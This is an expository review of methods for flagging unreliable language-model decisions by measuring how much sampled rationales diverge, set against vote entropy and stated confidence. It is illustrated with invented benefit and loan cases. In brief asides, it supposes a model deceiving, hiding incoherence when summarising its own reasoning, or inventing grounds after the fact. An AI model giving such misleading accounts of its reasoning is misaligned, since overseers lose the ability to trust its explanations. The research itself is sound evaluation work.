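# Disagreement among a language model's sampled reasons as a warning of unreliable decisions

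## The proposal and the two signals it competes with

A large language model writes text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. Organisations use these models to sort and decide cases, such as whether a post breaks a platform's rules, whether a police log mentions a mental health problem, or whether an applicant qualifies for a payment. The models make mistakes, and their wrong decisions read as fluently as their right ones, so users need a way to pick out doubtful cases and hand them to a person. Estimating this doubt is called uncertainty quantification. Some methods use the fact that a model may answer differently when given the same case twice. One of these measures rationale divergence, the degree to which the content of a model's reasons for a decision changes from one attempt to the next. Some researchers propose treating high rationale divergence as a sign that the decision is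 unreliable.

In an invented case, a woman applies for a disability allowance. The agency gives a language model her file and the scheme's rules, and asks it to grant or refuse the claim with a short explanation. The agency sends the identical request eight times, and all eight answers refuse the claim. The stated reason is excess savings in three answers, too short a residence in the country in two, an expired medical certificate in two, and a late application in one.

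Each sample is one answer, made up of a verdict (the decision) and a rationale (the explanation). Here the verdict is unanimous across all eight samples, but the rationales rest on four different grounds.

Samples can differ because the model computes probabilities for the next token (a word or part of a word) and the program then picks one. A setting called temperature controls the choice. At temperature zero the program always takes the likeliest token, so eight runs produce more or less the same answer. Above zero it draws at random according to the probabilities, and higher temperatures let unlikely tokens through more often. One early draw, such as "savings" instead of "residence", can change the rest of the explanation. In *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability*, Relins and Birks (2026) gave a model 3,850 passages from UK police incident logs five times each,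 at a temperature of 0.7, and asked for evidence of mental ill health, substance misuse, alcohol dependence and homelessness. They reasoned that moderate randomness leaves the label unchanged where the model's probabilities centre on one response, but that runs give different labels near a boundary between two.

Under the proposal, the agency should treat the four different grounds as a reason to doubt the verdict. If the file plainly showed savings above the limit, most of the rationales should mention savings. When the verdict stays the same but the reasons vary, the verdict may come from something other than the file, such as a general tendency to refuse claims of this sort, with a ground added afterwards to fit. So the system compares the eight rationales, scores how much they differ, and sends high-scoring cases to a caseworker. But the reasons may also vary because the woman fails all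 four conditions and each sample mentions only one. Defenders of the proposal therefore have to show that, over many cases, varied reasons accompany wrong verdicts often enough to justify a caseworker's time, and that the variation provides information that two more easily obtained signals don't.

### Counting verdicts

The simpler of the two signals ignores the rationales and looks at label disagreement, meaning how far the sampled verdicts differ. Suppose that another claim comes back with six refusals and two grants. The vote share of the majority verdict is 6/8, or 0.75. Entropy expresses the same split as an amount of uncertainty:

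$$H = -\sum_v p_v \ln p_v$$

where $p_v$ is the share of samples that give verdict $v$. For the 6-to-2 vote this comes to $-(0.75 \ln 0.75 + 0.25 \ln 0.25) \approx 0.56$. An even 4-to-4 split gives 0.69, the most that two possible verdicts allow. For the 8-to-0 vote there is only one term, $-(1 \cdot \ln 1)$, and the entropy is zero. With two verdicts, vote share and entropy put cases in the same order. With more labels they can part company: a vote of 5, 3 and a vote of 5, 1, 1, 1 have the same majority share, but the second has the higher entropy (1.07 against 0.66).

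Sampling answers and counting them became a standard technique after Wang, Wei and colleagues introduced self-consistency in March 2022, in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. To get better answers, they prompted a model to reason step by step, sampled 40 solutions at temperatures of 0.5 or 0.7, discarded the reasoning and took the most common final answer. This raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B model from 56.5% to 74.4% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They also found that the share of samples agreeing with the winning answer rose and fell with accuracy, and suggested treating low agreement as a sign of low confidence.

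Wang and colleagues treat variety in the sampled reasons as reassuring, which is awkward for the proposal. In one of their problems, a cyclist stops twice on a 60-mile trip, once after 20 miles and once 15 miles before the end, and the question is how far apart the stops are. One sampled solution subtracts both numbers from 60, while another places the second stop at mile 45 and subtracts 20. Both arrive at 25. Wang and colleagues compare this to a person who trusts a conclusion more after reaching it in several ways. On this view, an 8-to-0 vote with four different grounds is better evidence than an 8-to-0 vote with one ground repeated. The proposal implies the opposite, and which view is right may well depend on whether the different reasons are different routes through the same facts or different claims about what the facts are. Wang and colleagues also noticed that a correct verdict can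 rest on false details. One sampled path rightly denied that Albany, Georgia is the most populous Albany in the United States but got the population figures wrong.

### Grouping answers by meaning

Counting requires verdicts that match exactly, and free-text answers seldom do. A model that alternates between "Paris" and "It's Paris" is not uncertain about the answer. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, February 2023) addressed this by introducing semantic entropy, the entropy of sampled outputs after those with the same meaning are grouped. The method samples a set of answers to one question and puts two answers in the same group when each entails the other, meaning that the truth of either guarantees the truth of the other. It tests entailment in the context of the question because "Paris" by itself states nothing. It then adds up the probabilities of the answers in each group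 and computes the entropy over the groups.

Kuhn and colleagues give an example using the capital of France. If the model gives "Paris" with probability 0.5, "Rome" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1, each answer has a different meaning and the entropy is 0.94. If the second answer is "It's Paris" instead, the first two form one group with probability 0.9 and the entropy drops to 0.33. A small separate language model, trained to classify pairs of sentences, does the entailment test. Kuhn and colleagues checked it against 300 answers that they had labelled by hand, and it was right 92.7% of the time on one set of questions and 95.5% on another.

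Temperature mattered a good deal. A higher temperature gives more varied samples, which cover more of the possible meanings but are also more often wrong. The best compromise in their experiments was 0.5. They add that semantic entropy, like every method in the family, detects when a model wavers between answers but does not protect against a model that deceives.

When the verdicts come from a fixed list, as in the benefits case, each label has a distinct meaning, so semantic entropy over the verdicts is the same as label entropy. Grouping rationales instead is possible but harder, because a rationale, unlike a short answer, usually makes several claims.

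### Asking the model

The other competing signal is stated confidence, the probability the model gives, when asked, that its verdict is right. The agency adds a line to its request ("state from 0 to 100 how sure you are") and gets a number along with the verdict, using a fraction of the computation needed for eight samples.

A variant takes the model's confidence from its token probabilities instead of asking it for a number. The AI company Anthropic proposed it in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (July 2022). The model proposes an answer, and a second prompt shows it that answer and asks whether it is true or false. The confidence score, written P(True), is the probability the model assigns to the word "True". Anthropic's researchers reported that larger models were well calibrated on multiple-choice and true/false questions in a suitable format, meaning that answers given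 a probability of 80% were right about 80% of the time. P(True) improved when the model could look over several of its own samples before judging one of them. The method requires access to token probabilities, which some commercial providers do not release, whereas any model can be asked to state a number.

### Scoring a warning signal

Ten invented cases can illustrate the measures needed to compare these signals. For each case, the agency has sampled eight verdicts and knows from a later review whether the majority verdict was right.

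| Case | Vote | Entropy | Majority verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8–0 | 0 | right |
| B | 8–0 | 0 | right |
| C | 8–0 | 0 | right |
| D | 8–0 | 0 | wrong |
| E | 7–1 | 0.38 | right |
| F | 7–1 | 0.38 | right |
| G | 6–2 | 0.56 | right |
| H | 6–2 | 0.56 | wrong |
| I | 5–3 | 0.66 | right |
| J | 5–3 | 0.66 | wrong |

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a score ranks a randomly chosen wrong case as more doubtful than a randomly chosen right one. Three wrong cases and seven right ones make 21 pairs. A pair counts as 1 if the wrong case has the higher entropy and as half if the two tie. Case J is above six of the right cases and ties with I, for 6.5. Case H is above five and ties with G, for 5.5. Case D ties with A, B and C, for 1.5. The total is 13.5 out of 21, an AUROC of 0.64. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC depends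 only on the order of the scores, so a model that puts its confidence at 97% when right and 96% when wrong has a perfect AUROC but very poor calibration.

To run the system, the agency also needs to know its coverage, the share of cases it decides without a person, and its selective risk, the error rate among those cases. If the system decides only the unanimous cases, coverage is 40% and selective risk is one in four. Adding the 7–1 cases raises coverage to 60% and lowers the risk to one in six, because both added verdicts are right. Adding the 6–2 cases gives 80% and one in four, and deciding everything gives 100% and three in ten. In practice the agency would choose its cut-off on a calibration set, a batch of cases with known outcomes, and hope that new cases resemble it. No cut-off on the vote removes the error in case D without also sending A, B and C to a caseworker.

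### How well the two rivals predict errors

All sampling methods assume that answers which resemble the other samples are more likely to be right. Xiao, Bhattacharjya and colleagues (2025), in *The Consistency Hypothesis in Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models*, call this the consistency hypothesis and test three versions of it. In the first, a correct answer is more similar to the other correct answers than an incorrect answer is. In the second, correct answers resemble each other more than incorrect answers do. Applying either version requires knowing which answers are correct, so only the third, "sim-any", is useful in practice. In that version, a correct answer is more similar than an incorrect one to all the other samples, correct or not.

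Xiao and colleagues drew 30 samples per item, five at each of six temperatures from 0.25 to 1.5, on eight datasets covering question answering, summarising and turning plain-language requests into database queries. For most of the experiments they measured similarity by word overlap. All three versions of the hypothesis held on average on all eight datasets, "sim-any" least strongly. As they point out, an average over a whole dataset is weak support for a warning that has to work on individual cases. They also found the hypothesis weaker on two of the three database tasks when the model had been fine-tuned for that kind of task, and they suspect that fine-tuning makes the wrong answers more alike. Fine-tuning a model on an agency's own past decisions might weaken the warning in the same way.

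Jerge and Evans (2026), in *NoisyCoconut*, varied a model's answers by adding random noise to its hidden state, the list of numbers that carries its computation from step to step, rather than by drawing tokens at random. The model then continued from the altered state. They ran five openly available models of 7 to 20 billion parameters five times per question, on 1,000 questions from each of three benchmarks, two in mathematics and one in general knowledge. When only two or three runs agreed, the most common answer was typically wrong 40% to 70% of the time. When all five agreed, the error rate was generally below 15%. On GSM8K, every model was more than 90% accurate when its five runs agreed. A reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek's R1 scored 62.0% there on a single run and 95.2% when all five agreed.

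On GSM8K, each model's runs were unanimous on only 31% to 53% of the questions, so a system that answered only those would leave the other 47% to 69% to a person. Some unanimous answers were also wrong. At 31.4% coverage and 95.2% accuracy, the DeepSeek model gave about 15 unanimous wrong answers per thousand questions. The method also needs access to the hidden state, which rules out models available only through a text interface. Still, errors were concentrated where the runs disagreed, across all five models and all three benchmarks.

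It is less clear whether agreement does better than stated confidence. Kuhn and colleagues reported AUROCs of 0.83 and 0.77 for semantic entropy on two sets of questions, well ahead of P(True), though they ran P(True) on smaller models and with fewer worked examples in the prompt than its inventors had. Two later comparisons reached opposite results. Podolak and Verma (2025), in *Read Your Own Mind*, put 270 open-ended questions to a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek's R1. Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, tested Qwen3-32B on four classification tasks, including labelling the sentiment of film reviews and the topic of questions. The table gives the AUROCs from both comparisons and from Xiao and colleagues.

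| Work | Task | Agreement among samples | The model's own confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiao and colleagues | questions about a passage | 0.82–0.85 | 0.59 (P(True)) |
| Xiao and colleagues | general-knowledge questions | 0.80 | 0.68 (P(True)) |
| Xiao and colleagues | writing database queries | 0.74–0.76 | 0.54 (P(True)) |
| Podolak and Verma | open questions, confidence without prior reasoning | 0.88 | 0.56 (stated) |
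| Podolak and Verma | open questions, confidence after about 220 tokens of reasoning | 0.88 | 0.72 (stated) |
| Merdjanovska and colleagues | assigning labels from a fixed list | 0.57 | 0.66 (stated) |

Xiao and colleagues present their similarity scores as clearly better than an older clustering-based method, for which they report AUROCs of 0.18, 0.20 and 0.31. AUROCs that far below 0.5 mean the older method separates the cases well but ranks them in the wrong order. Reversing the ranking gives 0.82, 0.80 and 0.69, which removes most of the claimed advantage. Their comparison with P(True) doesn't have this problem, but it used models of 13 and 34 billion parameters, and Anthropic's researchers had reported that P(True) improves with scale.

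Podolak and Verma's results depend heavily on how much text the model may produce. Semantic entropy used ten sampled answers, which took about fourteen times as many tokens as an answer with only a confidence percentage. When they forced the model to reason for about as many tokens before stating its confidence, much of the gap between the two methods closed, and on fact-retrieval questions nearly all of it did (0.84 against 0.89). At around 3,400 tokens, stated confidence reached 0.85. A second model that estimated the answer's chance of being right from the reasoning alone did almost as well (0.84). They conclude that the stated number mostly summarises the alternatives that came up during the reasoning. If so, the text of a model's reasons contains information about error, which is encouraging for the proposal, although one long chain of reasoning differs from eight short rationales side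 by side.

Semantic entropy ranked its answers better, but those answers, chosen by majority among the ten samples, were right 37% of the time, while the answers given after 220 tokens of reasoning were right 55% of the time. An agency that cares about selective risk might reasonably prefer the weaker signal because the answers that come with it are more accurate.

The reversal in the last row of the table probably has to do with the task. An open question has any number of wrong answers, so a model that is guessing tends to give a different answer each time. With a short list of labels, it can easily guess the same one every time. Deciding a benefits claim has only two labels, so this can happen there. The number of samples matters too. Merdjanovska and colleagues drew four per item because performance had levelled off quickly in earlier work, but four votes can split in only a few ways.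 As a result, even the ranking of methods depended on how the evaluation curve was drawn. On a related measure, the area under the curve of accuracy against the share of cases rejected, vote share came first or last among five methods, depending on whether the few available points were joined with straight lines or steps. They argue for steps, because straight lines include cut-offs that nobody could set.

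Stated confidence is also coarse. On the film reviews, Qwen3-32B used only eight distinct values, and more than half of its answers came with exactly 95%. Someone who wanted a selective risk of at most 2% had to reject 39.7% of the reviews, because the next lower setting rejected 23.6% and left a risk of 2.1%. Merdjanovska and colleagues smooth the numbers by averaging over the probabilities of the digits, which gives hundreds of distinct values but again requires token probabilities. This raises the AUROC only from 0.66 to 0.67.

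So neither competing signal is strong on closed decisions, and two recent studies help to explain why. In *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026) had seven models label 3,000 tweets for offensive language and hate speech, running each model three times on each of twelve versions of the task. They measured agreement by kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Repeated runs of the same model on the same version agreed with a median kappa of 0.91, but agreement with the majority of human raters was only 0.54. The models reliably repeated their labels even on tweets where people disagreed with them, and label disagreement can't warn of an unreliable decision when the label stays the same.

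A model's stated confidence matched how often it would repeat its own label more closely than how often people would agree with that label. Confidence changed for reasons unrelated to the tweet. For example, putting six tweets into one prompt lowered the average confidence in the offensive-language labels by 6.6 percentage points. Asking for a confidence score also changed the labels themselves, raising the share of tweets labelled offensive by 2.3 points and lowering the share labelled hate speech by 1.0.

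The same holds for single cases in the police logs. Relins and Birks reviewed 250 passages by hand. Where the five runs mostly found no evidence, the reviewers agreed with that finding more than 96% of the time on each of the four topics. Where at least three runs returned the strongest label and at most one found no evidence, they agreed with all 57 labels for mental ill health and all 29 for homelessness, but with only 16 of 34 for substance misuse. The errors on substance misuse followed patterns. The model took a single instance of drug use as a sign of long-term abuse, and it confused drinking with drug use. These mistakes come from how the model reads certain passages, so they recur from run to run, and more runs will not expose them.

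Label disagreement gives the same score, zero, to every case on which all the samples agree, whether the verdict is right or wrong. In the ten-case table, ranking D above A, B and C, with no other change, would raise the AUROC from 0.64 to 0.71. It would also let the system decide A, B and C, three of the ten cases, without an error, which no cut-off on the vote allows. Stated confidence could in principle supply that ranking, but it is 95% more often than not, so it gives little basis for one. That leaves the rationales. The woman whose claim the model refused on four grounds and the next applicant, whom it refused eight times for the same excess savings, both have a verdict entropy of zero. When the rationales are grouped by ground, her eight have an entropy of 1.32 and the next applicant's have an entropy of zero.

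## How divergence among rationales is measured

The entropy of 1.32 for the woman's eight rationales came from grouping them by the ground each one gives, which is easy in an invented example. Rationales from a real system are paragraphs of free text, so measuring their entropy requires a rule for deciding when two of them give the same reason. These rules range from counting shared words to comparing diagrams of the reasoning, and they can lead to opposite results even on very short texts.

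Suppose that a bank asks a model three times whether to approve a home loan. The model refuses each time, with these rationales:

- R1: Refuse the loan because her debts are too high for her income.
- R2: Refuse the loan because she owes too much compared with what she earns.
- R3: Refuse the loan because her savings are too low for the deposit.

R2 paraphrases R1, while R3 is based on a different reason. The table compares the three pairs of rationales. The counts of shared word pairs are exact, but the other scores are plausible values invented for illustration.

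| Pair | Ground | Adjacent word pairs in common | Cosine similarity (illustrative) | Entailment in each direction (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 and R2 | same | 3 | 0.86 | 0.92 and 0.88 |
| R1 and R3 | different | 5 | 0.71 | 0.04 and 0.03 |
| R2 and R3 | different | 3 | 0.62 | 0.03 and 0.05 |

### Word overlap

The measures that need the least computation compare the rationales' words directly. Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe (2026) used two of them in *Are You Sure You're Sure?* to study instruction tuning, the extra training that turns a text predictor into an assistant that follows requests. For each multiple-choice question, they prompted the model to think step by step and sampled five rationales of at most 100 tokens at a temperature of 0.7.

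Their first measure, Unique-2, is the number of different pairs of adjacent words across all the rationales, divided by the total number of pairs. The three loan rationales contain 34 pairs, of which 26 are different, so Unique-2 is 0.76. A higher value means more varied wording.

Self-BLEU compares each rationale with the others. BLEU comes from machine translation, where it scores a translation by how many of its word sequences also occur in reference translations. Self-BLEU uses the other rationales as the references. In R1, 8 of the 12 single words also occur in R2 or R3 (the second "her" doesn't count, because neither of them uses the word twice). So do 5 of its 11 word pairs, 3 of its 10 triples and 2 of its 9 sequences of four. The score is the geometric mean of these shares:

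$$\left(\tfrac{8}{12}\cdot\tfrac{5}{11}\cdot\tfrac{3}{10}\cdot\tfrac{2}{9}\right)^{1/4}\approx 0.38$$

BLEU also penalizes texts shorter than their references, which makes no difference here. R3 also scores 0.38 and R2 scores 0.20, so the average is 0.32. Because a high Self-BLEU means the texts are similar, Proskurina and colleagues report 1 minus the score, which is 0.68 here.

By this measure R2 differs most from the others, although it gives the same reason as R1. R1 shares more word pairs with R3 because both follow the same sentence pattern. The sample rationales that Proskurina and colleagues print have the same problem. All ten, from the base and tuned versions of one model, answer a school science question about perfume spreading through a classroom, and they explain diffusion in essentially the same way. They differ in phrasing and order, and one starts by eliminating the wrong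 options, so nearly all the variety that a word count finds among them is paraphrase.

The two measures can also move in opposite directions. On a set of common-sense questions, instruction tuning raised Mistral-7B's Unique-2 from 0.719 to 0.750 but lowered its 1 minus Self-BLEU from 0.833 to 0.745. One likely cause is that Unique-2 falls when a single rationale repeats itself, whereas Self-BLEU only compares a rationale with the others. A model that repeats itself less within each rationale can therefore score higher on Unique-2 while its five rationales become more alike. Length also matters because longer texts repeat more word pairs. Proskurina and colleagues ran a separate comparison with rationales cut to matching lengths.

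### Similarity of embeddings

An embedding is a list of several hundred numbers that a model computes for a text. Its developers train the model to give texts with similar meanings similar lists. The usual comparison is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and close to 0 when their directions are unrelated.

Wawer and Chudziak (2026), in *Knowing When to Escalate*, applied this to content moderation. They ran one model five times on each post with five different prompts, which told it to concentrate on harm, context, community norms, free expression or the law. Each run returned a decision to keep or remove the post, along with a written justification. They embedded the whole justification with an openly available model and averaged the similarity over all pairs:

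$$\bar{s} = \frac{2}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i<j}\cos(\mathbf{e}_i,\mathbf{e}_j)$$

Here $N$ is the number of rationales and $\mathbf{e}_i$ is the embedding of rationale $i$. Divergence is $1-\bar{s}$. The loan rationales have a mean similarity of (0.86 + 0.71 + 0.62)/3 = 0.73 and a divergence of 0.27.

The mean of the pairwise similarities can hide a single stray rationale. If seven of eight rationales resemble one another at 0.9 and the eighth resembles them at only 0.5, the mean is still 0.8, so it helps to look at the minimum, 0.5 here, or the variance. Wawer and Chudziak compute both.

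To separate similar rationales from dissimilar ones, they tried cut-offs from 0.60 to 0.85 on 200 calibration posts and chose 0.72, which best identified the posts that human annotators disagreed about. At 0.72, the bank's three rationales would narrowly count as similar, although one relies on a different reason. But the cut-off is specific to one embedding model and one type of text, so the bank would have to choose its own.

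Embeddings do worst when two reasons use nearly the same words to make opposite claims. Suppose two sampled reasons for refusing a loan are "because she has too much existing credit" and "because she has too little existing credit". Banks refuse people on either ground, but both can't be true of the same applicant. The sentences differ by one word, so an embedding model might well score their similarity at 0.95, above that of the paraphrases R1 and R2. An entailment model might put the probability that either sentence entails the other at 0.01, and the probability that they contradict each other at 0.98. All these scores are illustrative. Whole justifications share a subject as well as words, which raises their similarity further. Wawer and Chudziak acknowledge that the similarity describes the surface content of the justifications, not the process behind the decision.

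### Mutual entailment between concluding claims

Kuhn and colleagues grouped short answers with an entailment model, which takes two statements and returns the probabilities that the first entails the second, contradicts it, or does neither. In *Unanimously Wrong*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) applied such a model to the rationales behind unanimous verdicts from a system that samples eight answers to each multiple-choice medical question.

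First, a program extracts a concluding claim from each rationale. It removes the marked final answer, splits the text into sentences and looks at the last five. It keeps up to three sentences that contain one of nine cues, such as "therefore", "correct", "option" or "most likely". If it finds none, it keeps the last sentence. Then the entailment model scores every pair of claims in both directions. The final score, which they call rationale semantic entropy (RSE), keeps the lower probability for each pair and averages over the pairs:

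$$\text{RSE} = \frac{2}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i<j}\min(e_{ij},\,e_{ji})$$

where $e_{ij}$ is the probability that claim $i$ entails claim $j$. For the loan rationales, the lower probabilities are 0.88, 0.03 and 0.03, so RSE is 0.31. Three paraphrases would score around 0.9.

The name RSE is misleading because, unlike ordinary semantic entropy, which is high when answers scatter, RSE is high when the rationales support one another. A high value is therefore a reason to trust the verdict. The measure of divergence is $1-\text{RSE}$, which is 0.69 here.

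Taking the lower of the two entailment probabilities prevents a broad claim from counting as agreement with a narrow one. A rationale that cites both excessive debts and low savings entails R1 and R3, but neither R1 nor R3 entails it. This rule is strict when a decision has several valid grounds. If the applicant fails on both debts and savings, the rationale that names both scores low against each rationale that names one, although all three are correct.

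Wang, Wang and Yang give two reasons for scoring claims instead of whole rationales. First, their entailment model accepts at most 256 tokens and the rationales are hundreds of tokens long, so truncation would remove much of the text and determine which parts were compared. Second, two rationales about the same medical question discuss the same options and anatomy whether or not they agree, so the scores would mostly reflect the shared topic. They extract the claims with a fixed rule, partly because it takes almost no computation and partly because a language model asked to summarise its own reasoning might hide the incoherence that the score is meant to detect.

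A serious weakness of the extraction is that it can discard the reasoning that distinguishes the rationales. On a unanimous vote the conclusions agree by definition, and the concluding sentence often just repeats the verdict. In the worked example in *Unanimously Wrong*, the rationale runs to 1,367 characters about a type of antibody, but the extracted claim is only that option C is the most accurate description of its function. Likewise, if R1, R2 and R3 each ended with the separate sentence "Therefore, the bank should refuse the loan", the rule would extract that sentence three times, RSE would be close to 1, and the different ground in R3 would be lost. The rule sometimes also keeps sentences that eliminate other options, which preserves some of the reasoning, but how much probably varies from one question to the next.

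The average of the entailment probabilities replaces the grouping step of ordinary semantic entropy. Entropy over groups is highest when every claim is in its own group, which gives $\ln 8 \approx 2.08$ for eight claims. Wang, Wang and Yang found that the most suspicious questions all reach this maximum. Suppose the entailment probabilities are around 0.45 for every pair on one question and around 0.02 on another. Both are below the threshold for grouping claims together, so both questions get the same score of 2.08, which doesn't show which is worse. The average distinguishes them, but in practice the gain was small. The AUROC for finding wrong unanimous verdicts rose from 0.578 to 0.587 on one set of medical questions and from 0.593 to 0.613 on another.

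RSE also has no term for contradiction. R1 and R3 score 0.03 and are compatible, since a person can have both large debts and small savings. "Too much existing credit" and "too little existing credit" score 0.01 but are incompatible. The difference matters to the bank, because two incompatible rationales can't both be right about the applicant. The entailment model already computes a contradiction probability for every pair, so a system could report it separately with almost no extra computation.

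Another way to keep the grounds is to compare all the steps and not just the last one. Da, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Uncertainty of LLM Explanations*, describe an older measure of this type, called Chain-of-Thought Agreement (CoTA). For explanations $a$ and $b$ with $N_a$ and $N_b$ steps, it is

$$\text{CoTA}(a,b)=\frac{1}{N_a+N_b}\left(\sum_{i}\max_{j}E(a_i,b_j)+\sum_{j}\max_{i}E(b_j,a_i)\right)$$

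where $E$ is 1 if the entailment model finds that the first step entails the second, with a threshold of 0.7, and 0 otherwise. The result is the share of steps that have a match in the other explanation. If R1 and R3 each consist of a ground and the step "refuse the loan", and only the refusals match, their agreement is 2 out of 4, or 0.5. R1 and R2 would score 1. The weakness here is padding. Steps that restate the question will match in any two explanations and raise the agreement between them.

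### Sorting rationales with a judging model

A system can also ask a language model to sort all the rationales at once into distinct lines of reasoning, instead of scoring pairs. A program can then compute the entropy of the groups, as in the benefits example. A good judge would put R1 and R2 together and R3 by itself, which gives an entropy of $-(\tfrac{2}{3}\ln\tfrac{2}{3}+\tfrac{1}{3}\ln\tfrac{1}{3})\approx 0.64$. Three separate groups would give 1.10.

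Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) group rationales in this way for a medical task in *RareLens*. Their system gives a patient's record from a first clinic visit to several language models, and each returns a rare-disease risk score, the main clinical factors and a rationale. They found an average of six distinct chains of reasoning per case, and any two models shared a chain in fewer than 25% of cases.

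These figures compare models with different training data, not repeated samples from one model, so they are weak evidence of how much one model's rationales would vary. The verdicts varied too, and two models typically gave the same risk score in fewer than 20% of cases. Chen and colleagues train a further model to combine the conflicting outputs into one decision, and report that it does better than taking the mean, median or most common value. Their system got 39% right on cases that at least ten models had got wrong. Disagreement contains useful information in this setting, but the system uses it to change the verdict, whereas the proposal uses it to call a person.

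The main difficulty with sorting is deciding how fine the groups should be. A judge might reasonably put "debts too high for her income" and "income too low for her debts" in one group or two, and a judge that groups by "affordability" might include R3 as well. Rationales that cite two grounds don't fit neatly into any group. The entropy depends on these choices, and a judge may make them differently from one run to the next. If the judge is the model that wrote the rationales, it may smooth over incoherence here as well.

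An organisation with written rules can avoid much of this. The benefits agency knows the conditions of its scheme, so it can give the judge a short list of them and have it label each rationale with the condition cited, instead of letting the judge create its own groups. A caseworker can then check a sample of the labels by hand.

### Scoring the reasons inside one explanation

An explanation often contains several reasons, and whether two samples really disagree depends on how those reasons support the verdict. *Argument-Based Consistency in Toxicity Explanations of LLMs* (Mothilal, Roy and colleagues, 2025) examines this for models that judge whether a text is toxic. Its measure, ArC, draws on informal logic, the study of arguments in everyday language. One violation is enough to make a text toxic, so each reason given for a toxic verdict should be sufficient alone. For a non-toxic verdict,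 every reason is necessary, because dropping one leaves a possible violation unchecked.

ArC first prompts the model for a stance and a list of reasons. It then shows the model the list and asks whether it needs anything more. Finally, it tests the reasons one at a time, either by showing a single reason and asking whether it is enough, if the stance is toxic, or by leaving one out and asking whether something is missing, if the stance is non-toxic.

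All six scores use the model's confidence in a reason $r$, which comes from the token probabilities:

$$C(r)=\exp\left(\sum_i w_i \ln p_i\right)$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability of token $i$ and $w_i$ is its weight. The weights sum to 1 and are larger for tokens whose removal changes the meaning of the sentence more. So $C$ is a weighted geometric mean of the token probabilities.

Two of the scores cover the first answer. Strength of support averages, over the reasons, 0.8 times the confidence plus 0.2 times the similarity to the text under judgment. Diversity in support measures how different the reasons are from each other:

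$$\text{DiS}=\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}h(r_i,r_j)\,C(r_j)$$

where $n$ is the number of reasons and $h$ is 1 minus the semantic similarity of two reasons. Two further scores rate any extra reasons that the model adds in the second stage, one for information in the text and one for outside knowledge. High values are bad, because they mean that the model left out something it could confidently supply. The score for sufficiency is

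$$\text{RS}=w_S\cdot C(Y)\cdot(1-I)$$

$Y$ is the model's answer to whether the single reason is enough, and $w_S$ is 1 if that answer is yes, 0.5 if it is doubtful and 0.1 if it is no. $I$ is the average of the confidence and novelty of any reasons the model still adds. The necessity score has the same form, but rises when the model confidently produces something close to the missing reason.

Mothilal and colleagues ran four models on five datasets of toxic and non-toxic texts. The largest, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, gave the most diverse reasons (DiS of 0.35 to 0.40, against 0.26 to 0.32 for the others) and upheld its full list of reasons on more than 90% of the texts in most settings. But its sufficiency scores were only 0.06 to 0.14, because it rarely treated one toxic feature as enough. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 had the best sufficiency scores, about 0.36 on average,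 but it often answered that a reason was enough and then added more. Ministral-8B had the best necessity scores, apparently because it responded that more reasons were needed regardless of its earlier stance.

ArC scores one explanation at a time, so it does not directly measure divergence among rationales, and it treats diversity within an explanation as a strength. The DiS formula would work equally well on reasons pooled from several samples, but a high value would then be a warning of an unreliable decision. ArC requires token probabilities, and because it relies heavily on semantic similarity, it shares the weaknesses of embeddings. There is also no ground truth to check it against, so Mothilal and colleagues could run only sanity checks.

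The asymmetry is useful even without the scores. A loan refusal is like a toxic label because one failed condition is enough, so R1 and R3 can both be true and complete. The applicant must meet every condition to be approved, as with a non-toxic label, so if one rationale cites only her low debts and another only her adequate savings, neither justifies the approval. The same divergence score is therefore more worrying for an approval than for a refusal, but none of the measures in this section accounts for this.

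### Reasoning as a graph

The most elaborate method compares the structure of the reasoning as well as its content. Da and colleagues use a series of prompts to build a graph for each sample. The model lists the sub-questions it would need to answer, answers each one, and then, following worked examples, links the sub-questions and answers into a path from the question to the result. The answers are the graph's nodes and the sub-questions are its edges.

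The distance between two graphs is the cheapest way of turning one into the other. Each node and edge gets an embedding $\mathbf{h}$. Replacing node $u$ with node $v$ costs $1-\cos(\mathbf{h}_u,\mathbf{h}_v)$, and the same formula applies to edges. Deleting a node costs 1 minus its average similarity to the other nodes in its own graph, so a redundant step is cheap to remove and an unusual one is expensive. A standard matching algorithm finds the pairing with the lowest total:

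$$d(G_1,G_2)=\min_{\text{matchings}}\left(\sum_{\text{matched}}c_{\text{replace}}+\sum_{\text{unmatched}}c_{\text{delete}}\right)$$

The fully written-out formula counts deletion costs only for unmatched parts of the first graph, so the distance from a long explanation to a short one can differ from the distance in the other direction.

The uncertainty score is the variance of all the pairwise distances, a strange choice because it can score complete disagreement lower than partial agreement. If two of three graphs are nearly identical and the third is different, with distances of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.8, the variance is 0.11. If all three are different, with distances of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.8, the variance is zero, the same as for three identical graphs. Including each graph's zero distance from itself changes the variances to 0.144 for partial agreement and 0.142 for complete disagreement, which is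 still the wrong order. The mean distance would rank them correctly, at 0.57 and 0.80.

Da and colleagues tested the score against faithfulness rather than correctness. Faithfulness here means how much the model's answer depends on its stated reasoning. They cut the reasoning off after each step and asked the model to answer from what remained. If it often gave its final answer without the later steps, those steps were unnecessary and faithfulness was low. A good uncertainty score should be low when faithfulness is high, so they looked for negative correlations. They ran the test with five models on yes/no questions and on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K.

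The graph method has the strongest negative correlation in only six of the ten combinations of model and dataset, although their caption describes it as consistently better than the four alternatives. Its correlations range from −0.43 (Llama 3.3 on mathematics) to +0.12 (Microsoft's Phi-4 on mathematics), which has the wrong sign. Phi-4 and the smallest Llama model also failed most often to produce a usable graph. The alternatives that take the variance of embedding distances or entailment scores were erratic, with correlations as high as +0.68. Using the variance may partly explain this. Easy questions may also contribute, because a model that can answer without the steps gets a low faithfulness score, however consistent its explanations are.

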